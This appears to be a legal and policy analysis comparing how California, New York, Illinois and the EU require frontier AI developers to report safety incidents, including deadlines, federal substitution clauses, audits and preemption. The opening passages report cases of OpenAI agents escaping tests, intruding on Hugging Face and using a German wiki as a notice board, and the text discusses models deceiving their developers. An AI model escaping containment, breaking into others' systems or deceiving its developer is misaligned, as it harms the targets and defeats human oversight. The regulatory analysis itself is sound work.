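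On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. If SB 53 required a report, it was therefore due by 5 August at the latest. California keeps these reports confidential, so the lack of a public record doesn't show that OpenAI failed to file one.

The case for an EU report is stronger. OpenAI has signed the Code, under which signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Counted from the public disclosure, the deadline was 26 July at the latest. The AI Act's reporting duty already applied, although the Commission couldn't impose fines until August.

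OpenAI could object that the AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx reports that this exclusion led experts to doubt that the Act applied. A Commission official, however, said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. The objection is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because OpenAI described only the other as prerelease. Maarten Herbosch (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

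On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI had informed the Commission before going public, as had Anthropic, which had just disclosed intrusions by its own models. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official as saying that the companies would provide more information and that the Commission might follow up more formally. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission later found the companies' voluntary information insufficient and asked for more. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's briefing contained everything the Code requires in a first report, or whether OpenAI also filed a formal report.

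The Commission has been clearer about two other incidents involving OpenAI. It confirmed receiving a formal report after thousands of agents used a German developers' wiki as a notice board, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). A spokesperson wouldn't say when the report arrived, so the public can't judge whether it was on time. A spokesperson also confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

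California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion on 16 November. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's poor safeguards created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That law allows claims based on violations of other statutes, so the complaint could rely partly on SB 53. However, CBS News doesn't mention SB 53 or a missing incident report. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge and that it had worked extensively to address it.

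The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. Allegations like this could matter more once the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Under those laws, a company that has learned enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred can't postpone the reporting deadline by failing to draw that conclusion. It is less clear whether a company has "learned" a fact recorded in an automated log that nobody has read.

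### One procedure for every regime

In its compliance framework, OpenAI describes a single internal process for AI safety incidents. The definitions in its AI Safety Incident Response Plan are broader than the legal ones, so staff can respond to a problem without first deciding which law covers it. They assess the severity, alert the right teams, investigate and contain the incident. OpenAI then checks whether it must report the incident under any law, or should do so under a voluntary commitment.

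This design suits a company with several regulators, because one investigation can supply the facts for every report. To work in practice, it needs more detail than OpenAI has made public. A workable version could have these steps:

1. Record the time when someone first notices the problem, and the time of each important discovery afterwards.
2. Decide within hours whether anyone is in imminent danger, and if so call the appropriate authority.
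3. Compare the event with the state and EU definitions separately.
4. Write one factual account that covers everything the Code requires in a first report, then add the reasons it is a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use.
5. Send the account to every authority entitled to a report, marking anything still unknown.
6. Schedule the EU updates, and send important corrections to everyone who received the original.

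An internal deadline of 48 hours from the first reasonable suspicion would be short enough for every required report except the 24-hour disclosure. California would then receive its report almost two weeks early and wouldn't first learn of the incident from New York, which may share such reports.

OpenAI says it will gather information for authorities from "the investigation and remediation phase". If staff waited for that phase to end before starting the legal check, they could easily miss a 72-hour deadline. OpenAI also promises to meet the required deadlines, so it presumably starts the check sooner, but the framework doesn't specify when.

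OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, some of which may also be reportable. Staff might treat a theft of model weights as an ordinary security breach under that plan before anyone connects it to an injury. Both plans therefore need the same legal check, and someone must be responsible for repeating it when the facts change. A theft that California doesn't at first require the company to report could become reportable when the company learns that somebody has died.

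### A common form and a shared deadline

In November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, according to MLex (2025). It also consulted on a proposed template for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, which have separate reporting rules. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that the Commission pointed in that consultation to international work on incidents, notably the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. But the template for models with systemic risk is for reports to the AI Office, and a developer still has to report separately to each state.

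A common form for the three states should be easy to design, because they already ask for the same four items. Adding the EU would take more work, but one form could still serve all four jurisdictions if it had a shared factual section and a short separate page for each authority's legal reasons and any extra questions. This would save time in an emergency and make reports easier to compare, provided the authorities agreed on how to describe the same event.

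Agreeing on a deadline would be harder. New York's 72-hour deadline was one of the most contentious points in the state's negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips. The main objection to such a short deadline is that early reports are less accurate. After three days, a company might know that its model weights were stolen without knowing who took them or how. If it blamed an outside thief and later found that an employee had done it, the authorities could have spent a week looking for the wrong person. Writing reports also takes time from the people trying to contain the incident, and a company that fears missing the deadline may report many false alarms.

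Accuracy matters to the Commission too. In the German wiki case, its spokesperson told reporters that notifications must be precise and faithful about the measures proposed. But a regulator that waits for a complete account may lose the chance to warn other possible victims. An authority can act usefully once it knows that a dangerous model has been stolen, even if the cause is unknown.

The Code deals with this by having developers report the basic facts first and the root cause later. The states could do the same by requiring a short alert within 72 hours and a fuller report within 15 days. They would also need to require corrections, since developers are currently allowed to leave mistakes in a first report. The objection about accuracy is a better reason to keep the first report short than to delay it. Federal rules that the states accept as a substitute could also align their deadlines,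 though developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

Even with a shared deadline, it would have been unclear whether California was entitled to a report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training or testing for "potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI uses the phrase to mean conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal, as Engadget quotes it, doesn't mention reporting. California would also have to widen its definition of a critical safety incident to clearly require developers to report such an intrusion when nobody was hurt.

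## Can compliance with one regime count as compliance with another?

Compliance with one regime usually doesn't count as compliance with another. A developer that follows the Code must still comply with SB 53, and complying with SB 53 doesn't satisfy the RAISE Act. The California, New York and Illinois laws each make their duties "cumulative" with duties under other laws, so meeting one set doesn't excuse a developer from another. Each state law does have a clause that can let a federal rule substitute for some of the state's own requirements, but none has such a clause for EU rules or another state's rules.

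It is easy to confuse four ways in which one regime can affect another:

| Relationship | What happens to the other duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed compliance | It remains, but the authority must treat a developer that meets one rule as having met the other | A federal incident-reporting rule that California has designated |
| Presumption of conformity | It remains, but the authority starts by assuming that the developer has met it | A European harmonised standard |
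| Reuse of a document | It remains, and each authority judges the document under its own law | OpenAI's California framework, which is also its public summary for the EU |
| Preemption | It disappears, because a higher law displaces it | A federal statute that overrides SB 53 |

Freshfields advises in a guide that companies already complying with the EU's rules for general-purpose models will be "well-positioned" for California's. These companies can reuse much of their testing and writing, but they must still publish a framework that covers California's ten subjects, and the state's Attorney General will judge that framework under California law.

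According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the law overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract prohibited a developer from disclosing an incident outside the federal government, the developer probably wouldn't have to report that incident to California. The White House has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but those laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act.

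### California's federal route

The clause is in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code. In Counsel Stack's copy, it works like this:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. It doesn't have to designate anything.
2. The federal text must contain requirements for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. It must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require a report to California.
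3. A frontier developer of any size that wants to follow the federal text declares this to the Office.
4. California then treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13, to the extent that it meets the federal standards.
5. If the developer falls short of the federal standards, it violates California law.
6. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the regulation. The Office must revoke it if the federal text no longer meets the conditions.

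Opting in can leave a developer with less time than California normally allows. Suppose the Office designates federal guidance that sets a five-day deadline for reports, and a developer declares that it will follow the guidance. The developer discovers an incident on 1 March 2027 and reports it to the federal agency on 10 March. California's ordinary deadline would have been 16 March, but the developer has violated California law because it missed the federal deadline.

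The developer might have avoided this by withdrawing its declaration on 4 March and reporting to California by 16 March. The section sets no notice period for withdrawal and doesn't prohibit it during an incident. Withdrawing on 7 March would be too late, because the violation would already have happened.

The federal guidance in this example could be entirely voluntary under federal law, but a developer that opted in would make it enforceable in California. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* similarly says that the Illinois Attorney General might be able to enforce federal requirements that the federal government chooses not to.

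The federal route doesn't cover the framework. Section 22757.13 deals with incident reports. The duty to write, publish and follow a framework is in section 22757.12, along with the duties to publish transparency reports and send the state summaries of internal-use risk. Even if Congress required a more demanding framework than California does, the Office couldn't use this clause to accept it in place of California's.

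The 24-hour warning about an imminent danger is in section 22757.13, so a federal rule could replace it. If the federal rule didn't require such a warning, the Office might reasonably refuse to designate the rule. If the Office designated it anyway, the words "to the extent" suggest that the developer would still have to give California's warning.

EU rules don't qualify because the clause accepts only US federal texts. The Legislature could have included foreign or international rules. It refers to international standards elsewhere in SB 53, where it requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate them.

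One drawback for California is that it might not learn of incidents reported only to a federal agency. Those incidents could then be missing from its annual public summary, which covers incidents that the Office has reviewed.

### The clauses in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have similar clauses, but New York requires copies of the federal reports and Illinois accepts only a federal regime that includes audits. The table draws on the bill texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

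| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the state designate a federal text? | No | No | Yes, but only one that meets the conditions |
| How it does so | Regulation | Regulation | Notice on the agency's website |
| Federal incident reporting | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter |
| Federal audits | Not needed | Not needed | Substantially equivalent or stricter |
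| What the developer can satisfy | The section on incident reporting | The duty to report incidents | The whole Act, to the extent that it meets the federal standards |
| Copies of federal reports | Not required | Sent to DIGIT at the same time | Not required by this clause |

Cooley calls New York's clause "federal reciprocity" and says it mirrors California's. The main difference is that New York receives copies, so it learns of an incident as soon as the federal government does. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the codified law, which contains the clause with the same conditions.

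A single federal rule might not satisfy all three states. A ten-day reporting deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. A 72-hour federal rule could satisfy California and New York, but Illinois couldn't designate it unless the federal regime also required independent audits of how developers assess catastrophic risk and report incidents.

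Illinois's wording is more open to dispute than California's about what a developer gains by meeting a designated federal law. California treats the developer as complying with "this section", while Illinois treats it as complying with "this Act". On a broad reading, the developer could ignore everything in SB 315, including the whistleblower protections and the annual disclosure statement. On the narrower reading in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer satisfies only the "corresponding requirements".

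The narrower reading seems better. The clause applies only "to the extent" that the developer meets the federal standards, and a federal rule on incidents and audits doesn't address whistleblower protection. But "this Act" must cover more than incident reports. If the federal law also required a framework, a developer in Illinois could plausibly rely on it for that duty too, which it couldn't do in California.

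### Has any state designated a federal rule?

No federal text is an obvious candidate for designation. McDonald Hopkins describes the federal requirements that Illinois might designate as future ones, "should they be enacted". Neither Cooley, writing about New York in March 2026, nor Morrison Foerster, writing about Illinois after the governor signed SB 315 in July, names a designated text. Both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so until then developers could use only California's clause.

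The White House accord of September 2026 is a poor fit for Illinois's condition. Its external auditor might help meet that condition, but the accord would also need incident reporting rules at least as strict as the state's.

A developer should therefore plan to report to each state separately, unless it finds a designation in California's or New York's regulations or on the Illinois agency's website. In California, it can file incident reports and internal-use summaries through the state portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

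California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which the governor signed in September 2026, can't serve as designated rules because they are state laws. SB 53, as enacted, also doesn't let a private audit or certificate replace any of its duties. One of the newer acts would therefore have to expressly provide a safe harbour from SB 53, and a developer shouldn't assume that it has one without finding that provision. It should also check what a safe harbour protects against, because a company with a defence against lawsuits by injured people could still owe the state a penalty for breaking its framework.

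### What the Code proves under Article 55

Article 55(2) of the AI Act gives a provider of a model with systemic risk three ways to show that it meets its duties:

- It may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published.
- It may comply with a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. This gives the provider a presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers.
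- If it does neither, it must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance.

Only the harmonised standard carries a presumption of conformity with the Act, though commentary sometimes attributes one to the Code as well. AI Frontiers, for example, wrote in July 2025 that companies following the Code gain a "presumption of conformity", so regulators will assume they comply.

In practice, following the Code has nearly the same effect as following a harmonised standard, given the Commission's focus on whether signatories follow the Code. The difference could matter in a dispute. For example, the AI Office might doubt whether a company tested its model properly for biological risk. If the company had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Office would start by assuming the tests were adequate and would need a reason to reject them. A signatory of the Code could offer its adherence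 as evidence, probably strong evidence, but the Act doesn't require the Office to make the same assumption.

The presumption also applies only to the obligations that the standard covers. If a standard covered testing but not incident reporting, following it would not help a provider that reported a death late.

Article 55(2) gives no special weight to a filing in an American state. A company outside the Code, such as Meta, could submit its California framework to the Commission as part of its alternative means of compliance. The Commission would assess the measures in the document, but its publication in California would add little, because no California official approves a framework before publication. A signatory could copy test results from its transparency report into its Model Report, but it would have to add the detail the Code requires.

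The audits that begin in Illinois in 2028 might carry more weight, since an independent auditor will have checked whether the company followed its own framework. But METR describes them as procedural audits, which don't assess whether a model is safe. They could help show the AI Office that a company did the tests it promised, but not that the tests were state of the art or that the remaining risk was acceptable.

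### Would the Code pass California's test?

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially equivalent." California can't designate the Code, but asking whether it would qualify is a good way to see what the phrase might mean. The table compares the Code with each part of California's incident rules.

| California's requirement | The Code's rule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Report theft of weights that leads to death or injury | Report a theft of weights within five days, whether or not it causes injury | Stricter |
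| Report harm from a catastrophic risk | Report deaths and serious harm to health or property within 10 or 15 days | Equivalent or stricter in nearly all cases |
| Report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | Report deaths and serious harm to health | Equivalent, except for minor injuries |
| Report a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No separate report if nobody is harmed | Weaker |
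| Warn a suitable authority within 24 hours of an imminent danger to life | No equivalent | Weaker |

The Code would probably meet the condition about purpose, since the systemic risks it covers include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The two regimes' deadlines differ more than Freshfields suggests. It calls their timing similar, but its comparison uses the AI Act's 15-day limit for high-risk systems, not the Code's mostly shorter deadlines.

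Whether compliance with the Code could count as compliance with California's rules depends on how the Office of Emergency Services compares the two. If it compared them as a whole, the Code could pass easily, because it covers many more events and mostly has shorter deadlines. If it checked California's requirements one at a time, the Code would fail on deception and on the 24-hour warning.

The item-by-item approach fits the law's purpose better. Deception is the only category of incident that must be reported before anyone is hurt, and extra reports about stolen weights wouldn't make up for losing that early warning. Minor injuries matter less, and the word "substantially" allows for small differences like that.

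If the clause covered foreign rules, the Office could accept reports under the Code for thefts, deaths and other serious harm, while developers continued to report deception and imminent dangers under California's rules. The words "to the extent" appear to allow a partial substitute like this.

New York and Illinois would also have grounds to object, because the Code's deadlines for reporting thefts and deaths are longer than their 72 hours. California's rules would clearly fail an EU test of equivalence, because they define an incident more narrowly and allow 15 days to report one.

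### Should the regimes recognise one another?

Under mutual recognition, each regime would accept compliance with the other as compliance with its own rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, a bill introduced in February 2026, proposed a one-sided version. It would shield a developer from liability for disasters that the developer didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol.

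A developer with a substantially similar protocol could satisfy SB 3444's conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements under Article 56, the part of the AI Act on codes of practice. It could instead agree with a federal agency to give the agency access to its models for testing. The bill would also accept compliance with another state's substantially similar framework. SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July, accepts neither the EU's requirements nor another state's.

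SB 3444 illustrates how recognition can go wrong. It refers to a developer that "agrees to be bound" by the EU requirements. It doesn't expressly require compliance, so a company that signed the Code and then ignored it could argue that it still qualified. The benefit to the developer was also unusually large, since a promise to follow EU rules could defeat compensation claims by people in Illinois harmed by its model. SB 53 avoids the first problem by making a failure to meet the federal standard a violation of California law.

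The best argument for recognition is that regulators would get more from the same work. A state office with a few staff could rely on the AI Office's specialists instead of repeating their checks. During an emergency, a developer could write one good report while its engineers dealt with the incident. Recognition could also draw companies into the stricter regime. If signing and following the Code satisfied some duties in California, a company such as Meta would have a new reason to sign. Developers would also have fewer accounts of the same tests to keep consistent.

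However, the regimes don't cover the same harms or require the same public disclosure. If California accepted a framework written for the Code, that framework might omit some of the crimes on the state's list. It might also go only to the AI Office, so outsiders would have no published promises to check.

Enforcement would be difficult too. California's Attorney General might have to prove that a company had broken the Code, using evidence held by the AI Office under EU confidentiality rules. A California judge could have to decide whether a test was "state-of-the-art" as a European document uses the term. If California left enforcement to the Commission instead, Californians would depend on a regulator that has no obligation to them and may have other priorities.

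A state would also give up some control over its own rules. The EU could revise the Code in a way that California's Legislature would not have approved. California guards against this for federal rules by requiring that a designation be revoked when the federal text stops meeting the conditions, and a clause for foreign rules would need the same protection. A formal agreement with the EU would also raise a constitutional question, because the US Constitution restricts agreements between a state and a foreign power without Congress's consent. California could more easily decide on its own to accept EU reports, without asking for anything in return.

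Incident reports are the best place to start, because the facts of an incident are the same everywhere and an authority can check quickly whether a report has arrived. A state could accept the report sent to the AI Office if it received a copy at the same time, as New York already requires for federal reports. The state would keep its own deadline and its own rules for any incident the Code doesn't cover.

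For frameworks, recognition between states would be much simpler than recognition across the Atlantic. New York requires frameworks to cover the same subjects as California does, but in more detail, so California would lose very little by accepting a published framework that complies with New York's law. New York would have less reason to accept one written only for California. California would still need to treat a breach of the New York framework as a violation of its own law, or its Attorney General would lose the power to act when a company broke its commitments.

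## Are the laws themselves becoming more alike?

The three state laws have become much more alike since mid-2025, mainly because New York and Illinois copied wording from California's SB 53. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill with its own definition of serious harm, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and penalties of up to $30 million. Nine months later, it had replaced most of that text with language from SB 53. Illinois began with the same language, borrowed several stricter rules from New York and added a yearly audit.

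### Three versions of the RAISE Act

The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dates from March 2025. Legislators removed its audit and its whistleblower protections before passing the bill in June. Governor Hochul then negotiated further changes, which the legislature made through a chapter amendment, a second bill that alters a newly signed law. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, according to Mondaq.

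The table compares the first version with the June text from the New York State Senate and with the final law.

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
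| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Same | Developer describes how it applies them |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Same | No such duty |
| Transparency report for each model | None | None | Required |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | None | None |
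| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, for fewer kinds of incident |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The first version allowed a $100 million penalty for a first violation by a developer that had spent $2 billion on training. The June text cut that to $10 million, and the final law to $1 million.

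The most important provision lost from the June text was its ban on releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Attorney General could have sought an injunction as well as a penalty, so she might have stopped a release before anyone was hurt. The ban would also have covered some internal models, because "deploy" included a developer's own use of a model for anything other than training and evaluation. The final law has no ban, and its penalty section doesn't mention injunctions. A company that follows a lax release process can therefore release a dangerous model without violating the RAISE Act.

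There were reasonable objections to the ban, since neither version of the bill defined "unreasonable" and a developer could not be sure in advance that a court would share its view of a biological risk. In *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, Gluck classes the ban as strict liability, which seems too strong because a developer could have defended itself by showing that the risk was reasonable. Gluck notes that SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, originally contained the same ban.

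Some of the changes made New York's law stricter. The casualty threshold fell by about half, and the definition of harm now includes models that evade control. Smaller frontier developers now have some duties, and large ones have to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. But the final law covers fewer crimes. The June text covered any crime under New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if a model committed it without meaningful human intervention. Large-scale criminal damage would have qualified, but under the final law it would normally have to involve a cyberattack.

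New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which had been in the bill from the start. The requirement to describe each subject "in detail" may also be left over from the June text, which used the same phrase about testing procedures. The amendment also removed the Attorney General's right to see frameworks with almost no redactions, though New York's new office could partly restore that right by regulation.

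The copying left at least one apparent mistake. The amending bill on the New York State Senate's website exempts internal-use risk reports made under section 1421 from public disclosure, but the duty to make them is in section 1422. In SB 53, the equivalent duty is in the same section as the framework, so the drafters probably moved the clause and forgot to update the cross-reference. A court would probably read the exemption as intended, though a journalist could challenge that reading.

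Comparisons written in 2025 do not reliably describe the current law. Gluck's table, for example, correctly shows that the June text had a release ban and did not require a transparency report, but the current law has no such ban and does require a report.

### What Illinois copied and what it added

SB 53 was a model for Illinois's SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Illinois bill had been in the legislature since January 2025, but a Senate floor amendment replaced its entire text, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Senate passed the new version on 21 May 2026, and the General Assembly completed passage on 29 May.

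The final text in the Illinois General Assembly's records combines provisions from California's and New York's laws. Its framework section uses California's phrase "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the ten subjects and omits New York's "in detail". Like California, Illinois protects whistleblowers and encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. It follows New York on the 72-hour deadline, the larger penalty for repeat violations, the disclosure statement and the administration fee.

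The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), an unsuccessful February bill, would already have required an annual audit. The audit wording Illinois enacted is much closer to New York's March 2025 bill than to that bill. Both texts start the duty 90 days after a developer first qualifies, unless the general start date is later. Both also call for a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel".

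Illinois enacted an audit requirement that New York and California had rejected. The New York proposal faced fierce opposition, according to CSIS. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. By 2026 the politics had changed enough that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported.

Illinois also makes a smaller addition, requiring large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable. Researchers could then compare many reports automatically, although the state hasn't prescribed a common format.

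### What the Illinois auditor checks

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to write and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send internal-use summaries and avoid misleading statements. This scope is narrower than the one Levi and colleagues describe, which covers the Act's obligations generally. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so the audit doesn't cover a late incident report unless the developer has also promised timely reporting in its framework.

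Suppose a framework requires an outside laboratory to test every new model for biological risk before release. The auditor could compare the date of the laboratory's report with the release date, and check that the laboratory tested the same model the company sold. If the company released a model before it was tested, the auditor would report the deviation if it was material, explain why it happened and recommend how to prevent another.

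The auditor doesn't have to test the model or decide whether it is safe. A company that follows its framework can receive a clean report even if the framework's biological threshold is too high for any foreseeable model to reach. An audit would be more likely to reveal that a company skipped a test than that it ran a bad one.

Two parts of the auditor's job require more judgement. Auditors must decide whether the framework really describes all ten subjects, so they may be among the first outsiders to report how little detail a compliant framework can contain. They must also assess whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. A safety chief who can delay a launch is better able to do this than one who only receives the test results, and auditors could point this out in their report.

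The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but payment can't depend on the result. Even so, an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient, and Illinois does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor.

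New York's abandoned clause would have entitled the Attorney General to see the unredacted audit report on request, while Illinois's SB 315 grants access "with redactions". Another clause in SB 315 exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public disclosure, so legislators may have expected the state to receive some, but the Act gives officials no clear right to demand them. It also sets no date for completing the first audit.

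There could also be too few auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing an OpenAI proposal for federal audits, notes that no certified group of assessors exists yet. Illinois doesn't require certification, but its developers will still need auditors who understand frontier models by 2028.

### Reverse federalism and the patchwork complaint

OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for states building a national standard by passing similar laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presents the company's argument that states should align on a few core elements because Congress has not passed a frontier law. Once several large states had done so, developers would face something close to a national rule, and Congress could adopt a standard that already works. The United States could then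 propose it to other countries.

Lehane names three core elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He says California, New York and Illinois have aligned on all three, but that is true only of the first two elements, because only Illinois requires audits. Lehane is partly describing the standard OpenAI would like, though it's notable that a developer wants the audit, the strictest of the three states' additions, to become the norm.

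The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also sees an emerging de facto national standard for transparency about the most advanced models. That description is fair for the framework and the transparency report, because a developer can use the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and list of ten subjects in all three states.

Lehane also warns that extra provisions lead to "policy creep", and he wants states to leave highly technical reviews and major national security risks to federal experts. A state that tested models itself, or revived New York's release ban, would depart from the approach he recommends. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 goes further and would write the state laws into a federal statute and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Alignment between states is therefore a temporary stage in OpenAI's plan.

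Critics of state regulation complain of a patchwork of laws that each add something different. Mondaq calls the RAISE Act "another unique state standard," although it borrows from California. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, by the association's count, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them.

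That count covers every kind of AI law, so it is weak evidence about frontier frameworks. The examples Schruers gave at a panel on 1 December were about online age checks (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His point about small businesses is also weak for these three laws, because most of the duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The complaint is stronger on incident deadlines, the level of detail in frameworks, disclosure statements and audits. Those differences cost money, but a large developer can handle most of them by adding to work it already does.

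Future bills could bring more variety. Utah's HB 286 used California's computing and revenue thresholds and set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It would also have required child protection plans for some chatbots and given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Utah Senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it, but its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

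### Federal proposals in December 2026

No federal statute had displaced the three state laws by early December 2026. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, instructed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order can still pressure states through lawsuits and funding, but New York and Illinois both adopted the final texts of their laws after Trump signed it.

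Congress could remove the state standard. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. It would therefore have replaced Illinois's yearly audit with a more frequent one and suspended any other state rules it didn't match.

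A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. Fiefia, one of the signatories, said at the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The Institute for Security and Technology is concerned that OpenAI's blueprint could leave a period when neither state nor federal rules worked, because preemption can take effect at once but the federal government would need years to develop tests and assessors.

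Obernolte and Trahan introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning incident reports, independent audits or openness about risks. That wording leaves room to argue that existing state laws would survive. On that reading, the bill would freeze the state standard roughly where it is and stop Utah from adding to it.

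On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a different approach, which Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect the public better. If Congress set a ten-day deadline for incident reports, it would replace California's 15 days but not the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. States could then only raise the standard, but companies would still have to deal with differences above the federal minimum. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" if it has a shorter deadline than the federal law but covers fewer incidents.

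Trahan hadn't released the full text of this version by late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. That probably improves the prospects for a floor. The present Congress ends in early January, so a bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### Has the standard risen or fallen?

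The answer depends on the starting point. Measured against SB 53, the later state laws are mostly stricter.

| Provision | California, 2025 | New York, 2026 | Illinois, 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk | Set the pattern | Copied | Copied | Level |
| Detail required in the framework | "Approaches" | "In detail" | "Approaches" | Up in New York only |
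| Incidents that developers must report | Set the pattern | Copied | Copied | Level |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Up |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly | Up in Illinois only |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None | Yes | Down in New York only |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year | Up |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | Up |

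The standard is now lower than the one New York's legislature passed in June 2025. New York has since dropped the release ban, the duty to have appropriate safeguards and most of the penalty. It also dropped the requirement to report stolen weights when nobody is hurt, and Illinois then copied this narrower definition of what must be reported.

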